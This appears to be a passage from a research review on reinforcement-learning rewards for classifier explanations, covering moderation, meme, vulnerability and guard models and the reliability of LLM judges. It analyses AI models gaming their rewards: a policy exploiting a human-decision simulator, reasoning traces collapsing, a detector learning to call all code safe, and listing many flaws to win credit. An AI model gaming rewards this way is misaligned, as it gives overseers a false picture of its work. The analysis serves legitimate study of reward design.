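The model trained with the encoder leads the one trained with ROUGE-L by 47 points on the standard Elo scale, which means its explanations would win about 57% of comparisons between the two. They would win about 60% against the model trained with an LLM judge. Answer accuracy was almost the same with all three rewards, at 58.1% with the encoder and 58.0% with each of the other two.

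Only language models compared the explanations, so the ratings may partly reflect a bias toward the tutors' style. Pappone and colleagues describe the result as better "faithfulness", but they measured which explanation a judge preferred, not what had produced the answer. They also warn that the encoder and the references limit the quality of the reward, and that models could still game it. The comparison also doesn't show how the encoder treats a negated explanation.

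### Readability

A readability formula needs no reference at all. A common one, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, estimates the US school grade a reader needs to have reached:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Consider this explanation for a mortgage applicant: "The lender denied your loan because your debts are high for your income, and you have missed two recent payments, so the risk of default is too great." It has 28 words and 35 syllables in one sentence:

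0.39 × 28 + 11.8 × (35 ÷ 28) − 15.59 ≈ 10.1

Now put a full stop after "income" and another after "payments", so that the next sentences begin with "And" and "So". The words are the same, but the average sentence has only 9.3 of them:

0.39 × 9.33 + 11.8 × (35 ÷ 28) − 15.59 ≈ 2.8

Two punctuation marks have lowered the reading grade level by more than seven grades. With an eighth-grade threshold, like the one in the mortgage system LEXMA, that change is enough to earn the full readability reward.

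The formula doesn't measure whether an explanation is true. Replacing "high" with "low" would make the reason for this denial absurd without changing the grade. A model can also lower the grade by choosing shorter words. Shorter words may help an applicant, but a content moderation model could write "mean words" instead of "dehumanising comparison", which drops the terms that connect the post to the rule.

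### Checking against known facts

An LLM judge can assess the content of an explanation, and it has an easier job if someone tells it the correct answer. VULPO's judge works from a checklist that draws on the public description of the flaw, the message that the programmers wrote when they fixed it, and the lines of code they changed. It briefly justifies each grade. Li and colleagues give the judge these instructions for vulnerable code:

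| Criterion | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | Quotes the faulty code | Names the right variable or nearby code, or quotes a large block that includes the fault | Cites the wrong code or none |
| Causal reasoning | Explains both the cause and the consequence | Describes the general problem but misses technical details | Gives wrong or generic reasons |

For code that programmers have already fixed, the judge checks whether the analysis points to the new safeguard and explains why it works.

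One of their examples is CVE-2025-21982, a flaw in which a function calls a helper function to get some text and uses the result without checking it. If memory runs out, the helper returns a null pointer, which refers to nothing, and using it can crash the program. An analysis that quotes the call and explains the missing check and its consequence would score 1 on both criteria. One that names the right variable but describes the problem only as unsafe pointer handling would probably score 0.5 on both.

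Without the record, the judge would have to find the flaw itself. In this example, nothing in the function shows that the helper can return a null pointer, and Li and colleagues report that models that see only the function consistently call it safe. Their judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. When they tested it as a detector, it correctly assessed both the vulnerable and the fixed version of the code in only 22.2% of attempts. Comparing an analysis with a written account of the flaw is much easier, although judges still make mistakes.

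For vulnerable code, the judge is instructed to ignore any unrelated flaws that the analysis reports, so a model could list several common flaws and earn credit if one is right. The fixed versions in the training data discourage this tactic, because reporting the repaired flaw there counts as wrong. But the checklist doesn't penalize false claims about other flaws in either version.

The meme researchers used more general criteria. InternVL3.5 and Phi-3.5-Vision, two models that can read images, graded the reasoning traces that GPT-4.1 had written for supervised fine-tuning. They scored each trace from 1 to 5 for informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness. A faithful trace based its reasoning on what was visible in the meme. The researchers used these scores to check the training data, not as a reward.

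Both judges gave averages well above 4 out of 5, and human annotators who checked a sample of the data gave averages between about 4.3 and 4.7. The grades suggest that the traces were convincing, but they are weaker evidence that the traces were right, because a meme has no equivalent of a patch against which to check an interpretation. Such grades would also give a training algorithm little basis for preferring one trace to another, since nearly all of them scored near the top of the scale.

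### Ranking instead of rating

In *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in trained scoring models, which they call score compression. Their task was to explain how two sentences are related, where the first may support the second, contradict it or do neither. For each pair, they assembled five explanations, from a good human one down to nonsense, and gave each a score between 0 and 1.

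They first trained a scoring model by regression to predict each explanation's score separately, with training that reduces squared error. Because squared error penalizes large mistakes most heavily, a model that can't distinguish a good explanation from a poor one does best by predicting the average of their scores.

ListNet, one of the ranking methods they tried, considers all five explanations together and turns their scores into shares:

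share of an explanation = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all five

In one example, the assigned scores are 0.92, 0.71, 0.58, 0.32 and 0.14, which give shares of 28%, 23%, 20%, 16% and 13%. Training brings the model's own shares closer to these. If the model gave all five the same score, each would have a share of 20%, and training would move the scores apart.

The next table shows how the two scoring models rated five explanations of why "A man is playing guitar on stage" supports "A musician is performing".

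| Explanation | Regression | ListNet |
|---|---|---|
| Playing guitar on stage is a form of musical performance | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| The first sentence supports the second, because playing guitar is performing music | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| The first sentence supports the second | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| The sentences contradict each other, because a man is not a musician | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Penguin migration patterns suggest umbrella distribution | 0.48 | 0.13 |

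Bailleux and colleagues measured the compression by dividing the standard deviation of the predicted scores by that of the assigned scores. A ratio of 1 means that the predictions are as spread out as the assigned scores. They then used the scoring models to reward GPT-2 medium, a small language model from 2019. They trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which preceded GRPO.

| How they trained the scoring model | Separation ratio | Training steps needed | Explanation quality, out of 5 | Explanations with errors |
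|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.089 | Never converged | 2.9 | 34% |
| Choosing the better of two explanations | 0.124 | 3,200 | 3.2 | 18% |
| ListNet | 0.920 | 1,000 | 4.1 | 9% |

Compression alone would do less harm under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation stretches small differences. If the five explanations above were one group, the advantages would range from about +1.0 to −1.5 with the regression scores and from about +1.4 to −1.4 with the ListNet scores. VULPO omits the division, so it would still be vulnerable to compression.

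But stretching the scores can't correct their order. Across 2,000 pairs of explanations, the regression model agreed with the intended order 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The ListNet model agreed 87% of the time.

The experiment makes ranking look easier than it would be in practice. Only the best of the five explanations came from a person, and the other four were fixed templates. A scoring model can learn to recognise templates without learning much about explanations. All four of the larger models ranked the candidates perfectly.

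The formula for the assigned scores also rewards surface features. It adds 0.05 for mentioning the label and 0.03 for words such as "because", and subtracts 0.10 from a good explanation of fewer than 15 words. The paper doesn't say who gave the quality ratings out of 5. It makes a good case that regression can produce a weak reward, but the size of ListNet's advantage on realistic explanations remains uncertain.

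### Whether a reader decides correctly

All these measures assess the text of an explanation. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead reward its effect on a reader. Their readers see a short social media post and decide whether a person or an AI wrote it. The model writes two to six hints that begin "Look for" and point to features of the post, but it never gives a verdict.

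The researchers took 2,260 Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT and had GPT-5.4 write an AI version of each. They used 60% of the combined posts to study readers, 25% for reinforcement learning and 15% for the final test. In the reader study, three commercial models wrote the hints, and 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 posts. The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time, recognising 61.2% of the human posts and 41.2% of the AI ones.

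Asking volunteers about every rollout would be far too slow, so Shu and colleagues trained a simulator to predict the volunteers' decisions. It consists of five small neural networks that take as input the internal state of a larger model, Qwen 3.6, after it has processed the post and the hints. The average of their outputs is the predicted probability that a reader answers "AI".

The simulator is informative but imprecise. On posts it hadn't seen, its log loss, a measure of error for predicted probabilities, was 0.57. A version that saw only the post scored 0.67, barely better than the 0.69 of a coin toss, so the hints clearly affected what readers decided. When the simulator had to pick which of two sets of hints for the same post had helped readers more, it was right 64.1% of the time, and 72.4% when readers' accuracy with the two sets differed by at least 25 percentage points. Its training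 data were also noisy, because only about four people on average had judged each set of hints.

The simulator then served as the grader in GRPO training, with Qwen 3.6 as the policy:

reward = log(predicted probability that a reader decides correctly)

A probability of 0.8 gives a reward of −0.22, 0.5 gives −0.69, and 0.2 gives −1.61. Going from 0.8 to 0.5 lowers the reward by 0.47, while the same drop from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers it by 0.92, so the logarithm penalises misleading hints most heavily. The researchers list using the logarithm as a limitation because they didn't compare it with rewarding the probability directly. Training also subtracted a small penalty for each token, a word or part of a word, to keep the hints short.

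In the final test, 1,277 people made 14,789 decisions about new posts. The researchers assigned them at random to different kinds of hints. The accuracies below are estimates that allow for differences between people and between posts.

| What readers saw | All posts | Human posts | AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post alone | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Hints from the untrained model | 51.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
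| Hints from the untrained model, prompted with helpful and misleading examples | 53.1% | 63.3% | 42.6% |
| Hints from a model trained on readers' preferences | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% |
| Hints from a model trained with a label reward | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.2% |
| Hints from a model trained on a simulator of LLM decisions | 55.2% | 61.9% | 48.3% |
| Hints from a model trained on the simulator of human decisions | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

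The model with the label reward identified 85.6% of posts correctly, but readers given its hints identified only 54.7% correctly.

Readers' preferences were also a poor guide to which hints helped. Shu and colleagues collected 18,891 choices between two sets of hints and trained a model to write what people preferred. Readers chose its hints over those of the commercial models 62.2% of the time, but its hints led to correct decisions nearly ten percentage points less often than those from the model trained on human decisions.

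A language model couldn't replace the human readers either. When the researchers asked Qwen 3.6 to act as a reader, it was right 76.4% of the time with the original hints, compared with 51.3% for people. A simulator trained on Qwen's decisions learned what helps a language model that can already recognise AI writing.

The successful hints seem to work mainly by pointing readers towards the right answer. Most models drew attention to informal or emotional wording even in AI posts, and readers took this as a sign of a human author. According to a classification by GPT-5.4, fewer than 40% of the other trained or prompted models' hints for AI posts pointed to AI authorship, compared with 81.4% after training on human decisions. In the first round of data, readers had been right about AI posts 65.3% of the time when the hints pointed to AI, and 37.3% when they pointed to a human. These figures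 alone would predict an accuracy of

0.814 × 65.3% + 0.186 × 37.3% ≈ 60.1%

which is very close to the 60.8% that the researchers observed. The calculation doesn't prove the cause, but it suggests that readers were largely following an unstated verdict. If so, simply showing them a label might have helped more. Anyone who copied the answers of the model with the label reward would have been right 85.6% of the time, but no group in the experiment saw a label.

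The reward also doesn't depend on whether a hint is good evidence. A misleading feature that happens to push readers towards the right answer gets the same reward as a genuine one.

The simulator predicted that readers would be right 71.2% of the time with hints from the policy trained on it, but the actual figure was 63.7% before statistical adjustment. For the other three trained models, its predictions were either accurate or too low. Shu and colleagues emphasise that its predictions of how often readers would answer "human" were off by only 4.5 percentage points on average across the four models. The overestimate for its own policy still suggests that the policy partly learned to exploit the simulator, although readers' real performance also improved.

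The method also worked on a second task, in which readers guessed whether a speech in the US Congress came from a Democrat or a Republican. Accuracy was 50.7% with the speech alone, 51.2% with hints from a prompted model and 61.7% with hints trained on human decisions. But the researchers had to build a new simulator, which required another 11,615 decisions from 2,413 people. A reward for moderators or security analysts would probably need decisions from people in those professions, who are much harder to recruit than volunteers on a website.

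## What changes when the explanation is rewarded as well as the label?

Rewarding a model's explanations as well as its labels might improve either or both. It might also add little, if rewarding labels alone already leads the model to reason well. Three projects compare a simpler reward with a richer one: Meta's moderation models, the classifier of hateful and propagandistic memes, and the vulnerability detector VULPO. All of these models write out their reasoning before giving a label, and the added rewards apply mainly to that reasoning rather than to a short explanation for a reader.

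### How a label reward shortens the reasoning

When Liu and colleagues at Meta rewarded their models for matching the correct label, the reasoning traces shrank, which is called length collapse. In a typical run, the traces went from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until the model wrote a few nearly empty phrases followed by "true" or "false". Performance on the labels soon stopped improving.

When only the label is rewarded, a careful trace of 250 words and an empty one of 20 get the same reward if both end in the right label. The standard GRPO formula, which Li and colleagues set out in the VULPO paper, divides each rollout's contribution by its length. If two rollouts both have an advantage of +1, each word in a 50-word rollout gets five times as much reinforcement as each word in a 250-word rollout. Among right answers, this favours short ones. Among wrong answers it favours long ones,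 because the penalty per word is smaller. To reduce this bias, Liu and colleagues switched to a calculation that treats each rollout as a whole. They also introduced a separate reward for length.

The shorter traces made the models look more factually accurate. Liu and colleagues checked the traces with Gemini-2.5-Pro and a smaller model built to detect unsupported statements. They measured "factuality", meaning whether a trace sticks to what the moderation policy says, and "faithfulness", meaning whether it follows its instructions, not whether it reflects what produced the label. The rate of factual errors fell during training, which they attribute largely to length collapse, because a trace that states fewer facts has fewer chances to get one wrong.

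Suppose each factual statement has a 5% chance of being wrong. A trace with 20 statements then contains at least one error 64% of the time, while a trace with four statements contains one only 19% of the time, even though the model's knowledge is the same. The expected error rate per statement is 5% in both cases.

The reasoning failed in different ways depending on where training started. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model made the traces drift off topic and break their instructions more often. When the researchers used supervised fine-tuning first, the traces kept their structure but contained more factual errors, and they read like orderly arguments for the correct label with little basis in the policy. Labels can apparently improve while the reasoning gets worse, since the same paper reports that models trained directly by reinforcement learning on a few hundred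 examples often labelled as well as models fine-tuned on tens of thousands.

### What the rubric added at Meta

Liu and colleagues then added the length and rubric terms to the reward and measured the effect on one of their three moderation tasks. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Reward | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 VL 7B |
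|---|---|---|
| Label and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| Label, format and length | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| Label, format, length and rubric | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

Rewarding length did not improve the first model's F1 score, so longer reasoning was not enough to improve its labels. With the rubric, both models reached an F1 score of about 0.6. Most of this last gain came from fewer false alarms. Precision rose from 0.41 to 0.54 for Qwen 3 8B and from 0.45 to 0.54 for Qwen 2.5 VL 7B. At a precision of 0.41, 59 of every 100 flagged posts are acceptable, compared with 46 at 0.54.

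The intervals overlap, so the differences are uncertain but could still be real. If these are 95% intervals and the errors in different rows are independent, the rise from the first row to the last is about 1.8 standard errors for Qwen 3 8B and 2.0 for Qwen 2.5 VL 7B. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96. The step that adds only the rubric is less certain, at 1.6 and 0.9 standard errors. Both models moved in the same direction, which counts in the rubric's favour. Comparing the models post by post on the same test data could give a more precise answer, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

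Results on this task also depend heavily on other training choices. Increasing the number of rollouts per post from 8 to 64 raised performance from 0.17 to 0.65, but with 128 it fell to 0.55. A larger batch, meaning more examples in each update, raised recall at 90% precision from 0.18 to 0.81. In a separate experiment on choosing training examples, Qwen 3 8B reached an F1 score of 0.87 on the same task, far above anything in the table. The paper doesn't explain the gap. The rubric may therefore have helped a model that was far from its best, and how much it would help a well-tuned one is unknown.

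Results from another task, where the rubric scores came from human annotations, provide some support. Adding the rubric to the label and format rewards raised the area under the precision–recall curve by 4%. This measure covers every possible threshold for flagging a post.

It is harder to tell whether the reasoning itself improved. The label reward levelled off early, while the rubric score kept rising for most of the training, and Liu and colleagues saw the reasoning become more detailed. But the model was trained directly to raise the rubric score, so the rise isn't independent evidence of better reasoning.

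### Shrinking traces in the meme classifier

The meme classifier had the same problem even though its explanations were already rewarded. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, the simpler reward includes a METEOR term for similarity to a reference explanation and a term for the explanation's length. On the Arabic dataset, the average output still became shorter while the reward kept rising. METEOR applies only to the explanation, which comes after the label, so the reasoning trace before the label could shrink without any loss of reward.

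Fine-tuning the model on traces written by GPT-4.1 before reinforcement learning slowed the shrinkage. Adding the thinking-length term, which penalises short traces, stopped it. The table shows the effect on the results. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Training | English accuracy | English macro-F1 | English METEOR | Arabic accuracy | Arabic macro-F1 | Arabic METEOR |
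|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.2% | 0.78 | 0.50 | 70.3% | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 81.2% | 0.79 | 0.52 | 72.9% | 0.577 | 0.441 |
| The same, with the thinking-length term | 82.0% | 0.80 | 0.52 | 72.6% | 0.597 | 0.441 |
| Plain classifier (Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct) | 78.0% | 0.77 | none | 76.6% | 0.594 | none |

The thinking-length term raised macro-F1 by one point on the English memes and two on the Arabic ones. The explanations stayed about as similar to the references as before, which is unsurprising because the term doesn't apply to the explanations.

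Gains of this size could easily be noise. Each result comes from one training run with one random seed. The developers tried three versions of supervised fine-tuning on the Arabic memes, which started at macro-F1 scores of 0.43, 0.51 and 0.54. After reinforcement learning without the thinking-length term, all three scored between 0.557 and 0.579, a spread as large as the gain from the thinking-length term. The paper's significance tests compare each model with its own starting point, so they show that reinforcement learning helped in most cases, but they don't test the thinking-length term.

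A few memes can move the score. In a later training stage, the rollouts voted on the labels of unlabelled memes, and Arabic macro-F1 rose from 0.597 to 0.612. The paper's recall figures imply that, out of 1,134 memes, the model got about eight more right in the three smaller classes and about six fewer in the largest. On the English memes, the same stage lowered recall for hateful memes from 72.9% to 64.4%. The model had begun to favour "not hateful", and the vote then rewarded it for matching its own most common answer.

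The plain classifier in the last row of the table returns a label without reasoning or explanation. On the Arabic memes it was four percentage points more accurate than the explaining classifier, a difference of about 45 memes, though the two had nearly the same macro-F1. On the English memes the explaining classifier was four points more accurate. A developer who needs only labels would have to test both.

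Every run of reinforcement learning on labelled memes includes the METEOR term, which rewards similarity to a reference explanation. The voting stage leaves it out, but also uses different memes, a different label reward and different weights. The experiments therefore can't show whether the term improves the labels, worsens them or makes no difference.

### Right labels with the wrong reasons

In vulnerability detection, rewarding only the label can reinforce mistaken reasoning. A model that calls a function vulnerable gets the reward if the function has a flaw, even if the model described a different one.

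Li and colleagues examined 5,527 correct detections by DeepSeek-R1. The model named the wrong type of vulnerability in 3,620 of them (65.5%). It named the right type in the other 1,907, but gave a wrong or unrelated root cause in 14.3% of those.

Among the analyses that named the wrong type, 7.5% still had the correct root cause. Putting these figures together gives the share of correct detections that also had the correct cause:

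(0.857 × 1,907 + 0.075 × 3,620) ÷ 5,527 ≈ 34%

If these had been rollouts in training with a label reward, about two thirds of the rewarded analyses would have had the wrong explanation.

Conventional scanners that search code for known patterns have the same weakness. Out of 984 vulnerable functions, Flawfinder flagged 204 but identified the actual flaw in only 16. Another scanner, Cppcheck, flagged 63 and identified the flaw in one. These tools look for risky commands, which often appear in code that has a different flaw.

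### What happened when VULPO's developers rewarded only the outcome

Before designing VULPO's reward, Li and colleagues tried two simpler ones. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on analyses of vulnerable and repaired code, then trained it with ordinary GRPO using each reward separately. One reward depended on whether the model correctly called the code vulnerable or safe, and the other on whether it named the correct type of vulnerability. Both models performed worse than they had before reinforcement learning.

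The second reward looks more demanding, but it made the problem worse, because the model learned to call everything safe. A short calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose the model thinks a function is vulnerable with probability p, and that it names the right type in a share q of the cases where there is a flaw. Saying "safe" earns 1 − p on average, and naming a type earns p × q. Naming a type pays better only if

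p > 1 ÷ (1 + q)

If the model names the right vulnerability type 30% of the time, answering "vulnerable" has a higher expected reward than answering "safe" only when the probability that the code is vulnerable exceeds 0.77. If it always named the right type, the threshold would be 0.5. A model that rarely assigns a probability above 0.77 will therefore get more reward by answering "safe", even for code it rates as more likely to be vulnerable than not.

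Li and colleagues' scoring exaggerates the failure of the first reward. Their tests count a detection only if an LLM judge finds the specific flaw in the model's analysis. This is a stricter standard than the one used in training, which rewarded the model for saying "vulnerable" for any reason. The drop may partly reflect worse detection and partly worse explanations, but the scores don't separate the two.

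Their main test uses pairs of functions, one with a flaw and one in which programmers have repaired it. A model passes a pair if it finds the flaw in the first function and classifies the second as free of it. The table below compares four models built on Qwen3-4B. One is Li and colleagues' reproduction of MARCO, an earlier method whose reward depends mainly on whether the verdict is right. The second and third columns are calculated from the paper's figures for the different ways of failing a pair.

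| Model | Both versions right | Finds the flaw in vulnerable code | Reports the repaired flaw in fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without further training | 7.5% | 8.6% | 4.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 17.3% | 5.4% |
| MARCO | 11.5% | 12.9% | 3.0% |
| VULPO | 22.6% | 28.0% | 11.6% |

MARCO rarely reports a flaw that isn't there, but it misses 87% of the real ones. VULPO finds more than twice as many real flaws, but it also makes nearly four times as many false reports on repaired code. Those extra false reports matter to a security team that already has too many alerts, and they aren't visible in the overall score.

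VULPO's advantage could have several sources, so Li and colleagues removed parts of the reward one at a time. Performance fell when they removed the causal reasoning score. It fell further, and training became unstable, when they also removed the localization score. This tests the explanation reward more fairly than the earlier comparison with GRPO, because the model still had to identify the right flaw to get the remaining outcome score. The results suggest that the causal reasoning score contributed more than the localization score, but the paper presents them only as training curves, with no final figures or repeated runs.

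They give exact results for VULPO's two difficulty factors, which put extra weight on vulnerable code and on hard examples.

| Difficulty factors | Both versions right, average attempt | Both versions right in at least one of eight attempts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19.9% | 44.9% | 36.7% |
| Vulnerable code only | 20.6% | 47.2% | 38.5% |
| Hard examples only | 20.1% | 46.2% | 37.3% |
| Both | 22.6% | 53.9% | 40.1% |

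Even without the two difficulty factors, the model passed 19.9% of pairs, compared with 15.0% after supervised fine-tuning. So most of the improvement over fine-tuning came from reinforcement learning with the graded analyses, and the rest came from the difficulty factors. The factor for vulnerable code counters the model's tendency to call everything safe. When its weight was too small, the model stayed reluctant to flag vulnerabilities, and when the weight was too large, performance fell again.

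A policy could also have learned to write answers that pass only with the judge that supplied its rewards. VULPO passed 22.6% of pairs with that judge and 22.3% when a different model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, judged the final answers, so its lead doesn't depend on the original judge.

### Detectors that label well without graded explanations

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Fake*, trained a model to detect fake images, audio and video, point out any alterations, and explain its verdict. They report that removing the explanation-related terms from the reward left detection almost unchanged but made the explanations substantially less similar to the reference explanations. They conclude from this that reinforcement learning mainly shapes the explanations rather than the labels.

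This evidence is weak because the paper gives no figures for the comparison, and its published reward formula has no explanation term to remove. The formula covers only the format, the verdict, the altered region of an image and the altered interval of a recording. The paper's other results also conflict with the conclusion, because reinforcement learning as a whole raised the accuracy of verdicts from 87.8% to 91.9% on images and from 83.4% to 89.8% on videos.

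*RSafe* gives firmer evidence that a model can learn to label well without having its reasoning graded. RSafe is a guard model, which checks users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies for harmful content. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained it from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 10,000 public examples. They prompted it to reason step by step about a list of safety policies before answering "safe" or "unsafe". They rewarded only the format and the label, and used no supervised fine-tuning.

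The table shows F1 scores on six public tests. The first three contain people's prompts and the last three contain chatbots' replies.

| Test | Without reinforcement learning | Without reasoning | RSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.668 | 0.652 | 0.728 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.758 | 0.780 | 0.764 |
| AegisSafetyTest | 0.819 | 0.815 | 0.849 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.840 | 0.846 | 0.921 |
| BeaverTails | 0.717 | 0.720 | 0.832 |
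| XSTestResponse | 0.374 | 0.474 | 0.816 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Combining reasoning with reinforcement learning did much better than using either alone, except on the OpenAI test. Much of the gap comes from XSTestResponse. Without it, the combined version would average 0.82 and the other two 0.76 each.

Zheng and colleagues also tested RSafe on WildGuardTest, which they had kept out of training. It matched Meta's LlamaGuard3-8B with an F1 score of 0.772. RSafe did better on prompts written to evade detection (0.668 against 0.609) and worse on ordinary ones (0.845 against 0.872). When the researchers put the dataset's own safety categories into the prompt, RSafe's overall score rose to 0.823. The model had evidently learned to apply rules given in the prompt, although nobody had graded how it applied them. These tests score only labels, so they don't show whether RSafe's reasons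 were correct.

Alibaba's guard model, described in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), gives its label in the first token of its output, and the probability of that token serves as a confidence score. A developer can stop there or let the model continue with an explanation. Larger language models wrote and checked the reasons in the model's 2.8 million training examples, and the paper reports a leading average F1 score across public safety tests. The model comes in two sizes, and the smaller one (0.6 billion parameters) learned from the larger one (8 billion).

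Giving the label first helps because long reasoning can make the confidence score less useful. Liu and colleagues at Meta found that after a reasoning trace, the probability of the label was usually close to 0 or 1, since the trace already contained the conclusion. That makes it difficult to set a threshold for flagging a post. Averaging over four sampled traces raised recall at 90% precision by 0.05 on one task. On another task, recall rose from 0.05 to 0.59 when the model gave a provisional label, answered specific questions about the post and then decided. Both methods need extra computation for every post.

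### Why the results differ

Task difficulty is one possible explanation. VULPO's starting model passed only 15% of pairs, and Meta's models had F1 scores below 0.5 before the developers added the length and rubric terms. These models made many labeling errors that better reasoning could correct. Omni-Fake's model was already between 83% and 91% accurate before reinforcement learning, so it had less room to improve.

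The effect probably also depends on what makes the task difficult. To find a missing check in code, a model may have to trace how two functions interact, which it can do in words. A fake image may contain statistical traces that a neural network can detect but that nobody would describe in a sentence. If the explanation plays little part in reaching the label, improving it won't improve the label much. This could plausibly explain the Omni-Fake result, but no experiment has tested it.

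A classifier with low initial accuracy doesn't always need its reasoning graded to improve. Reinforcement learning with a label reward raised RSafe's average F1 score from 0.70 to 0.82. Zheng and colleagues didn't try adding an explanation reward, which might have raised the score further.

The references also differ in how closely they relate to the label. VULPO's judge has a record of the actual flaw. A model that identifies that flaw has more or less determined the verdict, so the explanation reward works like a much more detailed label, one that is harder to guess because there are many possible causes and only two verdicts. Meta's rubric covers particular steps in the decision, such as whether the trace correctly compares two profile pictures. The meme classifier's METEOR term rewards similarity to the wording of one acceptable explanation, and a model can move closer to that wording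 without judging the meme any better.

The order of the output may matter as well. Meta's rubric and VULPO's judge grade reasoning that the model writes before its label, so better reasoning can lead to a different label. METEOR grades text that the meme classifier writes afterwards, when the label is already fixed. Rewarding that text can still affect future labels, because training changes the whole model, but the connection is less direct. (Even when the reasoning comes first, it may not be what determined the label.)

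Much also depends on the starting model, because a label reward can only reinforce good reasoning that already appears in some of the rollouts. Liu and colleagues found signs that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose more reliably among answers it could already produce. On one moderation task, it raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 0.72 to 0.82 for single answers, but only from 0.77 to 0.83 for a majority vote over 32 answers, so a single answer became almost as accurate as a vote.

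RSafe's starting model could already apply a safety policy fairly well, but the meme classifier's starting model couldn't classify Arabic propaganda as capably. When its developers skipped supervised fine-tuning, accuracy reached 70.9% but macro-F1 was only 0.33, which suggests the model mostly chose the largest class, which makes up 66% of the test set. Too much fine-tuning can also hurt performance. VULPO worked best after one to three passes through the fine-tuning data, and further passes reduced the share of pairs it solved in at least one of eight attempts. Li and colleagues suspect that the model had settled into fixed patterns of analysis and its analyses no longer varied enough for reinforcement learning to select from.

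A graded explanation may help partly because it provides a training signal even when all the rollouts for a post have the right label. Sampling more rollouts per post would make these groups rarer. If a model labels a post correctly 90% of the time, all the rollouts in a group of 8 will be right 43% of the time, but all the rollouts in a group of 64 only about 0.1% of the time. Larger groups with a plain label reward might therefore provide some of the rubric's benefit at Meta. Combining larger groups with graded explanations is hard because the judge has to read every rollout, and Liu and colleagues report that its capacity limits how many they can use.

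## How reliable are the models that grade explanations?

In one pass through VULPO's training data, the LLM judge grades eight analyses of each of 15,760 code samples, or about 126,000 analyses. Nobody can check that many by hand, so developers test a judge on a smaller set of explanations and count how often its verdicts are correct. The results depend heavily on who decides which verdicts are correct.

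### Agreement with people

*Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tests models that judge explanations of whether an image is real. The researchers started with 500 photographs and 500 images from ten image generators. Seven models labelled every image and explained their answers. The researchers randomly paired these responses into about 3,000 triplets, each with one image and two responses. For each triplet, human annotators could prefer either response, call a tie or mark both as bad. Their rubric included invented details, missed distortions and contradictions.

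In one image, a street sign reads "PARKING SKNE OEAROKY". A classifier's explanation mentioned the garbled text but attributed it to a later edit of a genuine photograph. A good judge should mark this explanation down, because garbled text is strong evidence that an image is AI-generated.

The same seven models then acted as judges. The table shows how often they agreed with the human labels. The last row shows how often two annotators agreed with each other on a separate set of 100 triplets.

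| Judge | Clear winners only | All four options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 60.6% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.3% | 29.4% |
| o3 | 82.2% | 64.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 77.1% | 31.4% |
| Two human annotators | 98.3% | 68.0% |

Yang and colleagues compare the best judge's score of 88.8% with the human score of 98.3% and conclude that judges still fall visibly short of people. But the human score covers only triplets where both annotators picked a winner. It corresponds to about 59 matches out of 60, so at least one annotator chose "tie" or "both bad" in roughly 40 of the 100 triplets. Over all four options, the annotators agreed with each other no more often than the best judges agreed with the benchmark's labels. The judges are worse than people at clear cases, making about 11 errors per 100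 compared with about two for people. In unclear cases, people disagree too often to set a standard.

The judges' scores for clear winners also seem to leave out difficult triplets. Annotators picked a winner in about 2,600 of the 3,000 triplets, so a judge that was right on 82% of those would score at least 70% over all four options. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 29%. Either the 82% excludes the many triplets where the model picked no winner, or the researchers made it pick one in a separate test. A judge that so often picks no winner would give the policy little to learn from if it were used as a grader in training.

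The annotators' preferences also had little to do with correct labels. GPT-4o labelled 92.3% of the images correctly, more than any other model, but its explanations won only 33% of their comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations won 90%, although it labelled only 75.5% of the images correctly. The rubric required annotators to assess an argument's logic whether or not its conclusion was right, so a judge that matched them perfectly could still favour a well-argued mistake. A developer using such a judge would need a separate label reward, and probably a gate.

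LLM judges can agree with each other more than they agree with people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people and three LLM judges score legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. On comprehensiveness, agreement was 0.41 among the LLM judges but only 0.09 among the people, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Each LLM judge's scores correlated weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. Some of that weakness must come from the people, since no judge can closely match such a noisy average.

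### Checking against a known cause

Human preference matters less when there is a record of the right answer. Li and colleagues tested three candidate judges for VULPO on 400 analyses by Qwen3-4B, the model they were about to train. The judges had the usual records of each flaw and its fix, and the researchers checked every judgment by hand.

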